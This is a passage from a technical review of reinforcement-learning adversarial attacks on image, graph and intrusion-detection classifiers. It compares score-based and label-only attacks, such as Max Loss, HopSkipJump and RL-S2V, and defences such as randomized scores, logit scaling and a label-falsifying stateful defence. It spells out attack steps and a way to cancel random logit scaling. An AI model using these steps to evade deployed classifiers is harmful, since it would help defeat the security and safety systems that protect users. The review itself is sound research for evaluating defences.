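The uneven split of those wins is harder to attribute to chance. If chance affected each class independently, the probability that any one condition would take at least 14 of 23 wins would be about one in 900. But if the classes share a policy or a seed, one lucky start can raise the success rate on many of them at once. Full scores could then win on ResNet18 and label-only access on DenseNet121 without any lasting difference between them, and only repeated runs could rule this out.

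Across the three classifiers, randomized scores were the clear winner in 7 of at least 52 cases that had one, whereas an even split among the four kinds of output would have given them 13. The claim that they can help an attacker therefore rests mostly on class 39, where they led by 16 points. Small random errors could hardly produce a lead that large, but reinforcement learning results can vary much more than that from run to run.

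### A similar experiment with three seeds

No one appears to have repeated the traffic-sign experiment. The closest later study, *Adversarial RL for Port-Scan Evasion* (North, Kaluskar and colleagues, 2026), uses network traffic instead of images. Its attacker probes a computer network for open ports while an intrusion detector on a Raspberry Pi, a small and cheap computer, monitors the traffic for scans. For each probe, the attacker chooses among 1,250 combinations of timing, type and size.

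The detector describes the traffic with 154 features, such as the share of recent connections that failed. In three separate conditions, the attacker observes none of these features, the 20 most important or all 154. Its reward depends only on the detector's verdict and on how long the attacker waits between probes. As in the traffic-sign experiment, the reward stays the same across conditions while the observation varies. North and colleagues call the third condition "white-box", although the attacker never sees the detector's weights.

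They trained each attacker for 500 episodes with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the future reward of every action. The attacker usually picks the action with the highest estimate. The table shows the percentage of probes that the detector classified as normal over the last 50 episodes, as a mean and standard deviation across three seeds. The final column is for a much simpler learner, run with one seed.

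| Detector | No features | 20 features | All 154 features | Simple learner, no features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 92.9 ± 2.8 | 61.9 ± 19.0 | 76.9 ± 2.3 | 97.4 |
| Convolutional network | 84.3 ± 12.3 | 84.9 ± 3.9 | 98.1 ± 0.4 | 99.8 |
| Small neural network | 97.6 ± 1.8 | 96.3 ± 0.5 | 98.3 ± 1.8 | 98.1 |

Seeing every feature helped against the convolutional network but hurt against XGBoost. This supports the suggestion by Bakos and colleagues that the value of information depends on the victim model. A single run can be misleading, though. With 20 features, the three attackers against XGBoost reached 84.2%, 63.7% and 37.8%. Any two of these results differ by more than the 16–17 points by which randomized scores led on class 39.

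North and colleagues suspected that the Q-network was overestimating the value of some actions, a known weakness of the method. They retrained the best of the three attackers with a standard correction for this, using the same seed. Its success rate fell from 84.2% to 46.2%, so overestimation is unlikely to be the main cause of the instability. They suggest that the attacker is unstable because its behaviour keeps changing the traffic statistics it observes, though they did not isolate the cause.

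These results make luck a serious possible explanation for class 39, although the standard deviation was below 4 points in seven of the nine conditions. They do not show how much PPO would vary on traffic signs, because the task and the learning method are different.

The simple learner in the last column is a multi-armed bandit, which ignores the network's state and keeps an average reward for each of the 1,250 actions. Although it saw none of the features, it beat every Q-network result against the first two detectors and came within 0.2 points of the best against the third. The choice of learning method therefore mattered at least as much as the features the attacker could see.

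Sharing seeds across experiments caused a further problem. With two of the three seeds, the Q-network attackers that saw no features took exactly the same sequence of actions against all three detectors, even though the rewards from XGBoost and the convolutional network agreed only 78% of the time. Similar results against several victim models can therefore amount to one result counted several times. Some recent work uses more seeds. For example, *REPLICANT* (2026) uses ten to evaluate a malware attacker that learns only from yes/no decisions.

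### What the traffic-sign experiment leaves open

Bakos and colleagues gave each attacker about 24 hours of training instead of a fixed number of queries. In that time, a slow classifier answers fewer queries than a fast one. An attacker that succeeds more often also completes more episodes with the same number of queries. At a success rate of 74% and 9.1 changes per success, an episode takes about 15 queries on average, compared with about 21 at a success rate of 50%. The experiment therefore cannot show how many queries an attacker saves by seeing the scores, although that saving is the main benefit theory predicts.

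Bakos and colleagues also counted successes during training and, unlike Domico and colleagues, didn't test the trained policy on new images. Some of the attacker's success may come from memorizing which pixels work on particular signs. A test on new images would be especially useful for comparing kinds of output. The policy may have already learned how the model responds to each change on a familiar sign, in which case the scores add little. On a new sign, the scores could indicate whether the policy's usual changes are working.

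The experiment also didn't compare the attacker with one that makes random changes. Picking pixels and intensities at random would fool the classifiers some of the time, and without knowing how often, we can't tell how much of the 73–83% came from learning. The simple bandit did well against the intrusion detectors, which shows why this baseline matters.

Some of the paper's broader claims do not match its results. The abstract says that randomized scores did better than other conditions by up to 20% on some classes, but the results show leads of 16–17 points over the conditions with true scores and up to 30 points over label-only access. The discussion warns that noise may create "long-term vulnerabilities", but by the end of training the average success rates were almost the same with and without noise. The conclusion recommends different defences for different classifiers. For DenseNet121,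 it favours the full list of true scores or the randomized list, and ranks label-only access last. That advice relies on the counts of class wins. Based on the averages, a defender has little reason to prefer one kind of output to another.

### Randomized scores against other attackers

Defenders usually randomize scores to stop attackers that rely on them at every step, such as Square Attack. The traffic-sign attacker's reward ignores the scores, so false scores may slow its learning but cannot cause it to be rewarded for a failed attack. Its ability to cope with them is therefore weak evidence of how well random scores protect against other attackers.

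They can protect well against attackers that do rely on scores. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, multiply all of a model's logits, the raw scores before conversion to probabilities, by a new random factor m at every query. The predicted label stays the same because m is always positive. The ratio between the probabilities of any two classes changes to

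p′ᵢ/p′ⱼ = (pᵢ/pⱼ)^m.

If two classes have probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20, their ratio is 4. With m = 0.5, the ratio becomes 2, and the attacker sees about 0.67 and 0.33. With m = 2, it becomes 16, and the attacker sees about 0.94 and 0.06. An attacker that sees the top score rise from 0.67 to 0.94 can't tell whether its last change was a mistake or m was larger.

Dashtbani and colleagues tested this on small colour images in ten classes, with up to 10,000 queries per image. Square Attack always succeeded against one undefended classifier. Its success rate fell to about 60% when m varied between 0.5 and 10, and to 43% when m could be as large as 1,000.

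An attacker can respond by sending each image several times and averaging the answers. Quadrupling the number of queries halves the typical random error. In a separate test with 1,000 search steps, Square Attack succeeded on 40.5% of images with one query per step and on 55.5% with ten, when m varied between 0.5 and 10. Averaging worked better against a defence that adds slight noise to the input image, raising the success rate from 56.8% to 82.7%.

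Random scaling may have a more basic weakness if the service returns the scaled logits themselves, as Dashtbani and colleagues assume. Because m multiplies every logit equally, an attacker could cancel it without any averaging by dividing the list of logits by its Euclidean length. The attacker could still see whether the gap between the top two classes was closing relative to the other scores. The Dirichlet defence avoids this weakness because it discards the true scores it replaces, but it leaves the most useful score exact.

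*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) argues that determined attackers can overcome random noise by averaging or making more queries. It favours altering the scores by a fixed rule that always gives the same answer for the same image, so averaging cannot remove the alteration.

An earlier defence of this kind appeared in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (2022), by Chen, Huang and colleagues. In its simplest version, it divides the possible margins between the top two classes into intervals of length τ and reverses the direction within each one. A true margin L appears to the attacker as

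2⌊L/τ⌋τ + τ − L,

where ⌊L/τ⌋ is L/τ rounded down to a whole number. With τ = 6, a margin of 5 appears as 1, and a margin of 4 appears as 2. An attacker that reduces the true margin from 5 to 4 thinks it has made things worse and undoes the change.

But an attacker who knows or guesses the rule can do the opposite of what the scores suggest. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) tested this with a version of Square Attack that switches direction whenever it stops making progress. The test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the victim model had classified correctly. Against one defended model, ordinary Square Attack left 79.9% of the predictions correct, while the switching version left 17.5%. Against a later form of the defence, which uses a wave-shaped rule, the figures were 61.7% and 41.5%.

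Fu and colleagues propose a rule that jumps between rising and falling segments, so an attacker cannot rely on either direction for long. On the same model, at least 66.3% of predictions stayed correct under the four attack strategies they tried, compared with 3.1% under ordinary Square Attack with no defence. None of those strategies used a policy trained over many images. Such an attacker could learn what the altered scores usually mean, as long as its reward came from the label. If its reward also came from the scores, as in the attack by Domico and colleagues, the altered scores could train it to do the wrong thing.

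Javeri and colleagues' defence alters the scores so that the direction that appears to help the attacker points away from the one that does. Their theorem gives an upper limit on how far an attacker that estimates gradients may still be from its goal after a given number of steps. The defence raises that limit, which allows slower progress but doesn't guarantee it, so the theorem doesn't prove, as they claim, that the defence slows such attackers down. Fu and colleagues make the same criticism of the theory behind an earlier noise defence.

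All these defences leave the predicted label unchanged, so they do little or nothing against an attacker that uses only labels. They also make the scores less useful to honest users. With the Dirichlet defence, a driver-assistance system would lose the information that "no entry" was a close second to "stop". Random scaling makes the stated confidence less accurate. For one classifier, Dashtbani and colleagues found that varying m between 0.5 and 10 raised the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 2.7 to 4.0 percentage points. They advise caution where people depend on accurate confidence scores, as in medicine.

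## Benchmark comparisons: attackers that use confidence scores

Bakos and colleagues varied what a single attacker could see. In a benchmark comparison, researchers instead run different attacks on the same victim models and compare success rates, query counts and distortion. The results help an attacker choose a method but are less useful for explaining why one method performs better, because the attacks may differ in search strategy, access to the model and amount of advance preparation.

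### How the Max Loss attacker takes a step

Domico and colleagues asked whether an attacker with experience beats attacks that start from scratch on every image. They named their two attackers for their objectives: Max Loss maximizes the model's loss, and Min Norm minimizes distortion. In their first version, they rewarded the attackers for reducing the margin. In a November 2025 revision, they replaced the margin with the logarithm of the model's confidence in the true label.

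The victim models classify small colour images from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes such as "horse" and "frog", and SVHN, which consists of digits from photographs of house numbers. Each image has 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1. ResNet-50 and VGG-16 are convolutional networks, and ViT-B/16 is a transformer.

At each step, the Max Loss attacker does the following:

1. It observes the current image, the true label and the model's scores for all ten classes.
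2. It picks five colour values and changes each by at most 0.05, or about 13 of the 255 brightness levels.
3. If the total change now has a Euclidean length above 0.3, it scales the change back to that length.
4. It submits the result to the victim model, using one query.
5. It keeps the change if the confidence in the true label has fallen, and otherwise returns to the previous image.
6. It receives the fall in log-confidence as its reward.

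Because the attacker keeps only changes that lower the confidence, the policy cannot collect rewards by raising and lowering it in turn.

The attacker soon nears the distortion limit. Each step makes five changes of 0.05, with a combined length of √5 × 0.05 ≈ 0.112, so seven steps on different colour values bring the total to about 0.296. After that, the attacker mostly has to move distortion from less useful places to more useful ones.

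### Min Norm and its misplaced weight

Min Norm has no fixed distortion limit. It keeps a change if

(fall in log-confidence) − c × (growth in distortion) > 0,

where a larger weight c makes distortion count for more. The paper gives two different formulas for the reward. In equation 9, c multiplies the other term:

c × (fall in log-confidence) − (growth in distortion).

In the discussion of how to choose c, the reward is the same expression as in the keep-or-undo rule, with c on the distortion.

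The two formulas give very different rewards because c is small. Domico and colleagues set it to 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and 0.001 on SVHN. Suppose a change lowers the confidence from 98% to 80%, a fall of 0.203 in log-confidence, and adds 0.112 of distortion. With c = 0.01, the formula in the discussion gives a reward of 0.203 − 0.001 = 0.202. Equation 9 gives 0.002 − 0.112 = −0.110, so the attacker would keep the change and be penalised for it.

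Equation 9 is probably left over from the first version of the paper, in which c multiplied the confidence term. In the experiments, success and distortion both fell as c rose, which fits the formula in the discussion. However, the keep-or-undo rule would have the same effect, so the results do not establish which reward the attacker received.

### Results on new images

Domico and colleagues trained the attackers on half of each test set, froze the policies, and compared them with three other attacks on the other half (5,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 13,016 for SVHN). Square Attack and Bandits use confidence scores. Bandits estimates the gradient using earlier estimates and the assumption that neighbouring pixels have similar effects. HopSkipJump uses only labels.

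The table shows the success rate and the average number of queries per successful attack. The average distortion was 0.30 for every attack except Min Norm, whose distortion appears in brackets.

| Victim model | Max Loss | Min Norm | Square Attack | Bandits | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 59%, 315 | 62%, 155 (0.35) | 53%, 335 | 44%, 635 | 31%, 681 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 64%, 259 | 55%, 103 (0.29) | 61%, 350 | 47%, 662 | 36%, 637 |
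| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/16 | 28%, 332 | 17%, 148 (0.12) | 31%, 344 | 8%, 516 | 13%, 904 |
| SVHN, ResNet-50 | 45%, 285 | 53%, 249 (0.36) | 48%, 263 | 39%, 556 | 30%, 705 |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 60%, 255 | 65%, 186 (0.42) | 48%, 273 | 46%, 537 | 38%, 639 |
| SVHN, ViT-B/16 | 32%, 344 | 18%, 192 (0.18) | 29%, 262 | 14%, 589 | 12%, 923 |

The paper's headline claim is that the RL attacker achieves up to 17% more success with 31% fewer queries. These figures match the comparison between Min Norm and Square Attack on SVHN with VGG-16. Min Norm had a 65% success rate with 186 queries, while Square Attack had 48% with 273, so the gain is 17 percentage points. But Min Norm's average distortion was 0.42, which is 40% more than Square Attack's 0.30, although Domico and colleagues describe the distortion of their attackers as equal or lower. Max Loss, with distortion equal to Square Attack's, gained 12 percentage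 points on the same model with about 7% fewer queries.

The same problem affects Min Norm's other wins. It had a higher success rate than Square Attack in three of the six cases, and its distortion was above 0.30 only in those three.

Max Loss allows a fairer comparison with Square Attack. It succeeded more often in four of the six cases and less often in two, CIFAR-10 with ViT-B/16 and SVHN with ResNet-50. On SVHN with ViT-B/16, it succeeded slightly more often but needed 344 queries per success, compared with 262 for Square Attack. Averaged over the six cases, Max Loss succeeded on 48% of images with 298 queries, and Square Attack on 45% with 305. The advantage is small, and the table doesn't show the spread across training runs.

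Square Attack's success rates of around 50% are low compared with other studies, where it succeeds on nearly every image. A tighter limit on distortion probably explains much of the difference. Krone and colleagues, for example, allow distortions nearly six times as large in Euclidean length on small images. The rates also appear to include images that the models misclassified before any attack, since Domico and colleagues equate success at zero distortion with the model's ordinary error rate. Those images make up 2% to 5% of each collection.

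### How much came from learning

Even before training, a Max Loss attacker has an effective method, a form of hill climbing in which it makes random changes and keeps those that lower the model's confidence. Javeri and colleagues note that such rules are common in attacks that query a model. Square Attack works on the same principle but chooses its changes in a carefully designed way.

Over 1,200 policy updates, training raised Max Loss's success rate by an average of 8.7% on ViT-B/16, 9.3% on ResNet-50 and 13.2% on VGG-16. If these are percentage points, the success rate on ResNet-50 rose from about 40% to 49%, so the attacker had roughly four-fifths of its final success rate before training. The proportion is similar on VGG-16 and about 70% on ViT-B/16. If the figures are relative increases, training contributed even less.

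Scores may therefore help this attacker mainly through its keep-or-undo rule, which works from the first episode, and less through what the policy learns. Comparing trained and untrained attackers under label-only access would help separate the two effects, but the benchmark does not include that comparison.

The query counts in the table exclude training. Domico and colleagues report the number of policy updates but not how many queries each update used. They used StableBaselines3, which by default collects 2,048 steps before each round of PPO training. If they kept that setting, ran one attack at a time and counted each round as one update, training took about 2.5 million queries. Other settings could easily change this estimate several-fold.

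Max Loss's largest saving over Square Attack was 91 queries per success, on CIFAR-10 with VGG-16. At that rate, an attacker would need about 27,000 successful attacks to offset the 2.5 million queries used in training. On SVHN with ResNet-50 or ViT-B/16, the attacker would never offset them, because Square Attack used fewer queries than Max Loss. Training may still be worthwhile for an attacker who cares more about success than about queries.

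### Other RL attackers that depend on scores

An earlier paper, *AutoAttacker* (Tsingenopoulos, Preuveneers and Joosen, 2019), also reused experience across images. It trained a policy to alter handwritten digits. The policy observes features of the image, the target label and the model's complete output, and it can change all 784 pixels at once. The reward rises with the target label's score and with its lead over the other labels.

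In Tsingenopoulos and colleagues' preliminary results, the average number of queries per successful attack is misleading because it leaves out failures. In targeted attacks with a limit of 0.3 on the change to each pixel, AutoAttacker averaged 19 queries per successful attack, while an evolutionary attack called GenAttack averaged 996. But GenAttack always succeeded, and AutoAttacker succeeded on only 6% of images because it stopped after 100 steps. Counting the queries from failed attacks, AutoAttacker used nearly 1,600 per success. Loosening the limit to 0.4 raised its success rate to 44%. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues argue that the approach should also work when the model answers only yes or no, but they left that experiment for future work.

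*PatchAttack* (Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020) uses scores only in the reward. Its attacker covers parts of a photograph with small textured patches, and a policy learns where to put each patch and which texture to use. In a targeted attack, the reward is the logarithm of the target label's score. In an untargeted attack, it is ln(1 − p), where p is the true label's score.

The attacker trains from scratch on each image, so it has no separate training phase. It succeeded more than 99% of the time with patches covering about 3% of the image in untargeted attacks and 10% in targeted ones. It also used information from outside the victim model, because Yang and colleagues prepared 30 textures for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes using its training photographs and a second neural network. The patches are plainly visible, so these success rates are not comparable with those of attacks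 that make faint changes.

*Robustness with Query-efficient Adversarial Attack using Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Babu and colleagues, 2023) presents an attacker that relies on scores even more heavily. It divides the image into patches of 2 × 2 pixels and measures how far confidence in the true label would fall if noise were added to each patch. The policy observes the patch rankings, the class scores and recent distortion. It then chooses how many of the most sensitive patches to add noise to, and how many of the least useful earlier changes to remove. The reward is the fall in confidence divided by the growth in distortion.

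After training, this attacker succeeded on every ImageNet photograph in the test. It averaged 169 queries against ResNet-50, compared with 401 for Square Attack, and 98 against VGG-16, compared with Square Attack's 142. However, CG-Attack, which uses surrogate models, averaged 77 queries against VGG-16, with a success rate of 99.4%.

These query counts are hard to reconcile with the method. A 224 × 224 pixel photograph contains 12,544 patches, so testing each one separately would take 12,544 queries at every step. The reported averages must omit these queries, unless the attacker tests many patches with one query or skips most of them. If the averages do omit them, the attacker's apparent advantage over Square Attack disappears. Either way, the averages exclude the queries used to train the policy.

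Krone and colleagues avoid both problems, because their attacker learns from scratch on every image and they count each query. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it averaged 107 queries against 147 for Square Attack, and both always succeeded. Against Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, Square Attack averaged fewer queries (221 against 239), but the RL attacker needed fewer on the hardest 5% of images. So learning within a single attack can reduce the number of queries needed, at least on some models.

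They also tested how much the form of the reward matters. Their attacker's reward compares the logarithm of the true label's score with the logarithm of its strongest rival's score. When they used the plain scores instead, the average number of queries rose from 107 to 579. The attacker received the same output in both cases, but logarithms make small early gains easier to detect. If a rival's score rises from 0.0001 to 0.0002, the plain score changes by only 0.0001, while its logarithm changes by 0.69.

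### Differences in access that look like differences in method

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50, Max Loss succeeded on 59% of images and HopSkipJump on 31%. Max Loss receives ten scores after every query, while HopSkipJump receives one label, so the 28-point gap cannot be credited entirely to reinforcement learning.

Square Attack's results suggest that most of the RL attacker's lead over HopSkipJump does not depend on learning. Square Attack has access to scores but no learned policy, and it beat HopSkipJump by 22 points on the same model. Across all six cases, it led HopSkipJump by an average of 18 points, compared with 21 for Max Loss, the RL attacker.

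Square Attack and HopSkipJump also search in different ways, so those 18 points do not measure the value of scores either. Javeri and colleagues describe score-based attacks as generally stronger than label-only ones, but in the table, Bandits did worse than HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10 with ViT-B/16 even though it uses scores. To isolate the effect of access, researchers have to keep the method as constant as possible.

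### One method at three levels of access

In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) adapted an attack method that doesn't use reinforcement learning to three levels of access: all scores, the top score alone, and labels alone. The task was to make an ImageNet classifier give a randomly chosen wrong label while changing no colour value by more than 0.05.

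With all scores, the attacker estimates the gradient from random test changes. For each random direction u, it submits the image shifted slightly along u and slightly against it. If σ is the size of the shift and P is the target label's score, the estimate from n such pairs is

(1/2nσ) × the sum of [P(x + σu) − P(x − σu)] u.

The estimate weights each direction positively if it raises the target's score and negatively if it lowers the score. The attacker then moves each colour value in the direction given by the estimate, as a white-box attacker would with the true gradient.

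An attacker who sees only the top score can't see the target label's score at first, because another label ranks higher. The attacker therefore starts with an image that the model already classifies as the target label, then moves it towards the original image in small steps, using the gradient estimate to keep the target label on top.

An attacker that sees only labels also needs a substitute for the confidence score. It adds slight random noise to many copies of the image and counts how many the model gives the target label. If 40 of 50 noisy copies receive that label, the substitute score is 0.8. The attack can then proceed as before, but each score takes 50 queries instead of one.

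| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries | Cost at $2.40 per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

Ilyas and colleagues cite this price for a commercial image service at the time. Giving the attacker only the top score instead of all scores multiplied the number of queries by about 4, and removing that last score multiplied it by another 54. The success rate fell by only nine percentage points overall. Theory predicts this pattern when less information mainly slows an attack. However, the attacks ran for very large numbers of queries, and a tighter limit would have turned many slow successes into failures.

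The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the first version starts from the original image while the other two start from a picture of the target class, and the label-only test covered 100 images instead of 1,000. The label-only figure also comes from an early technique. Sign-OPT, published a year later, gets useful information about a direction from a single query, so the 54-fold difference doesn't show how many queries label-only attackers need today.

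Ilyas and colleagues also used the top-score method against Google's Cloud Vision service, which returned up to ten labels with scores that were not probabilities. They report that this was the first targeted attack on the service.

### When an attack with labels beats one with scores

Later work on top-k access shows that an attacker can easily waste information. Suya and colleagues compared three targeted attacks in a setting where the model returns its top label and that label's score, with up to 100,000 queries per image. They tested the method of Ilyas and colleagues, their own adaptation of Square Attack to this setting, and SignFlip, a label-only attack that keeps the target label on top and ignores its score.

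The adapted Square Attack was the best attack designed for top-k access, clearly beating the older method as the number of queries grew. SignFlip, a label-only attack, still beat it over most of the query range. Having the score cannot make the problem harder, so SignFlip's lead must reflect how the attacks search. SignFlip benefited from years of research on label-only attacks, while hardly anyone had worked on the top-k setting.

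Suya and colleagues report that the best label-only attack succeeds about 20% of the time after 10,000 queries, by which point attacks with all scores succeed almost every time. They expect that a better design would let attackers with top-k access do much better than those with labels alone. Until such designs exist, a benchmark that compares attacks across access levels reflects both the value of the information and how far research has progressed at each level. They therefore recommend comparing attacks under the same threat model and including attacks that use less information than the setting allows.

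The top score should be much more useful in an untargeted attack. The true label is the top label until the attack succeeds, so the attacker sees the score it wants to lower. Until then, the Max Loss attacker of Domico and colleagues could compute its reward and apply its keep-or-undo rule with that score alone. It would lose only the other nine scores in its observation, and removing the other scores made little difference on average in the traffic-sign experiment.

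## Experiments with labels only, including false answers from the defender

Label-only access gives an attacker no sign of progress until the label changes. Researchers have used reinforcement learning here in three ways. A policy can choose every edit itself and learn from whether the finished attack worked. It can suggest which way to move an image that the model already gets wrong. It can also adjust the settings of a hand-designed attack.

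### Choosing the edits: attacks on graphs

In *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (2018), Dai, Li and colleagues attacked models that classify graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges. A lender might use such a model to judge customers partly by their connections, and a fraudster could try to look creditworthy by connecting to the right people.

The RL attacker, RL-S2V, adds or deletes a fixed number of edges. It gets no reward until the last edit, and then +1 if the model's label is wrong and −1 if it is right. A graph with 100 nodes has 4,950 possible edges, so the attacker picks one end of an edge and then the other, making two choices among about 100 nodes instead of one among thousands of edges. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, a 2020 review, describes RL-S2V as the first RL attack on graph data under black-box access.

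Dai and colleagues compared their reinforcement-learning attacker with three that don't use reinforcement learning. The first edits edges at random. The second, a genetic algorithm that needs the model's scores, keeps 100 altered versions of a graph and, for ten rounds, recombines those that raise the model's loss most. The third, a white-box attacker, computes how changing each possible edge would affect the loss and edits the edges with the largest effect.

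The table shows the victim model's accuracy in per cent, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. In the first task, the model counts the separate pieces of a random graph. The figures for this task are averages over 12 combinations of graph size and model. The other columns cover three citation networks and a network of online purchases with 2.4 million nodes, where the attacker could delete only one edge near the node it wanted misclassified.

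| Access and attacker | Counting pieces | Citeseer | Cora | Pubmed | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.9 | 71.6 | 81.0 | 79.9 | 88.7 |
| No queries, random edits | 83.1 | 67.6 | 78.5 | 79.0 | 87.4 |
| Label-only, RL-S2V | 61.2 | 62.7 | 71.2 | 72.8 | 85.4 |
| Scores, genetic algorithm | 57.7 | 63.7 | 71.2 | 72.3 | 86.0 |
| White-box, gradient | 73.9 | 63.0 | 71.3 | 72.4 | 86.3 |
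| Best possible deletion | – | 62.5 | 70.7 | 71.8 | 85.2 |

On the counting task, the genetic algorithm beat RL-S2V in all 12 combinations, by 3.4 points on average. The white-box attacker did much worse than both. Dai and colleagues suggest that the model's final step, which pools information from all the nodes, makes the gradient look similar for most edges.

With a single deletion, every attacker that used the model's output came within about a point of the best possible result. Rewarding only success loses little here, because each episode has only one edit to credit. Dai and colleagues note that RL-S2V could use the model's loss as its reward when scores are available, but they report no results for that version. The attackers in the table therefore differ in method as well as access level.

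RL-S2V's policy observes only the graph, so it needs the victim model's labels only during training. On new graphs in the counting task, the frozen policy cut accuracy to 59.4% without querying the victim model, compared with 82.8% for random edits. It generalised less well on the citation networks. On new Pubmed nodes, accuracy fell to 74.0%, compared with 79.0% for random edits and 71.0% for the best possible deletion. The paper does not report how many queries training used.

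### How HopSkipJump works

Label-only attacks on images usually begin with an image that the model already gives the label the attacker wants, as does the top-score attack of Ilyas and colleagues. To make a model call a horse a frog, the attacker alters a photograph of a frog to bring it closer to the photograph of the horse, while the model still labels it "frog". The distortion is the distance that remains between the two images.

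HopSkipJump, a widely used attack of this kind, repeats three steps:

1. It uses binary search to find the decision boundary on the line between the current image and the original.
2. It submits B copies of the boundary image, each shifted slightly in a random direction u. A copy counts as +1 if the model still answers "frog" and as −1 otherwise. The average of the directions, weighted by these signs, estimates the gradient.
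3. It moves the image along the estimated gradient, further into the "frog" region. The next search along the line to the original then usually ends closer to the horse.

The gradient points straight across the boundary, which isn't the best direction for getting closer to the original image. *Policy-Driven Attack* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a flat boundary in two dimensions. Suppose the original lies 4 units below the boundary, the current image is on the boundary 5 units from the original, and the attacker moves by 1 unit. Moving along the gradient and then back towards the original reduces the distance from 5 to about 4.67. The best direction leans towards the original and reduces the distance to about 4.43.

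### Learning where to search

Yan and colleagues train a policy network to suggest such directions. The network contains its own image classifier and suggests the direction that would raise this classifier's "frog" score fastest relative to its "horse" score, plus a learned correction. If the internal classifier comes to resemble the victim model, the policy supplies roughly the gradient that a white-box attacker could compute directly.

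At each step, the attacker tries the suggested direction and measures how much closer to the original image it gets. Suppose the distance falls by 0.4. The attacker then samples 25 similar directions and, using only labels from the model, gives each a reward of 0, 1 or 2. A direction earns 1 if it leads to a misclassified image no farther from the original than the current one, and 2 if that image is at least 0.1 closer (a quarter of 0.4). Checking this takes one or two queries per direction, far fewer than locating the boundary would take.

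The next table compares the average Euclidean distortion with HopSkipJump's in untargeted attacks on two of the victim models.

| Queries per image | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, learned policy | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump | 4.57 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| ImageNet, learned policy | 12.0 | 6.8 | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet, HopSkipJump | 36.6 | 14.3 | 4.8 | 1.5 |

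The learned policy is far ahead of HopSkipJump after 100 queries, but HopSkipJump catches up by 25,000. In targeted attacks on another CIFAR-10 model, HopSkipJump is already ahead at 5,000 queries, with a distortion of 0.40 against the policy's 0.68.

The early lead depends on pretraining, in which the network learns to imitate search directions that a simpler version of the attack found on other images. On MNIST's handwritten digits, the network without pretraining had a distortion of 4.99 after 1,000 queries, worse than HopSkipJump's 2.71. Pretraining with only 50 images reduced the distortion to 2.32, and using 5,000 images reduced it to 1.99.

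Yan and colleagues exclude pretraining from their query counts because they assume the attacker has many images to alter. For the CIFAR-10 models, they pretrained on 5,000 images and sampled 500 directions per step, so even one step per image would take at least 2.5 million queries. An attacker that accepted a distortion of 0.64 on the CIFAR-10 model in the table would save between 900 and 4,900 queries per image. It would therefore have to alter at least 500 images, and probably many times more, to save as many queries as pretraining used.

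Pretraining on a surrogate avoids those queries but gives a smaller, shorter-lived advantage. When Yan and colleagues pretrained the policy on one CIFAR-10 model and attacked another, its distortion after 100 queries was 2.06, compared with 3.04 for HopSkipJump. After 1,000 queries, HopSkipJump had the lower distortion, at 0.65 compared with 1.04 for the policy.

Label-only attacks can also save queries without reinforcement learning. *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (Park, Miller and McLaughlin, 2024) takes search directions from a ready-made surrogate model and switches to HopSkipJump's estimate when the surrogate's directions stop helping. It reports about five times the success rate of the attacks it was compared with, especially at budgets of 100 and 250 queries. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Shukla, Sahu and colleagues, 2021)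 restricts the search to a small set of broad image patterns, which in one example reduces the numbers to search over from 150,528 to 972. A statistical model then picks the most promising alteration to try next. With at most 1,000 queries, the paper reports success rates two to ten times those of earlier attacks. Both results suggest that much of the saving comes from prior knowledge about images and models, which a pretrained policy also supplies.

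### Adjusting an attack's settings

*AutoAttacker* left the case of yes/no answers for future work. Its first author, Tsingenopoulos, took up that case with Rimmer and other colleagues in *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023). They argue that learning to change thousands of colour values directly can be intractable, so their policy adjusts existing attacks instead.

For HopSkipJump, the policy sets the size of the random shifts, the number of shifted copies and the length of the move. The other attack, BAGS, walks randomly along the boundary, alternating sideways steps with steps towards the original image. It is biased towards smooth noise patterns and towards changes where the two images differ. The policy sets the lengths of both kinds of step and the strength of both biases.

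The policy observes a few summary numbers, including the number of queries used so far, the share that returned the target label and the remaining distance. Most of the rewards Tsingenopoulos and colleagues tried depend on how far the distance falls. A policy that controls three or four settings should need less experience than one that chooses pixels. According to the paper, PPO training takes 25,000–100,000 queries for BAGS and 5,000–50,000 for HopSkipJump. The paper also lists more training steps than queries, which is puzzling if every step uses at least one query. The team tried up to 30 combinations of training settings and rewards for each scenario, so the total for one scenario could reach 3 million queries.

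### A defence that lies

A stateful defence stores past queries and checks their sequence for signs of an attack. HopSkipJump is an obvious candidate for detection because it submits many nearly identical images. Earlier stateful defences kept a separate record for each account, so an attacker could evade them by opening several accounts. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues look only at the content of queries, not their source.

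The defence passes each image through a neural network that places similar images close together, even after rotation or added noise. If a new query falls within a certain radius of the last query classed as part of an attack, the defence treats it as part of the same attack and returns the model's second most likely label instead of the first. People choose the radius in the fixed version, while in the learning version a second RL policy sets it for each query and is rewarded for intercepting attacks and penalised for misleading honest users.

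Suppose the attacker has moved the frog picture slightly closer to the horse, and the model still scores "frog" highest. If the defence returns "horse", the attacker concludes that it has crossed the boundary and turns back.

### What the propositions prove

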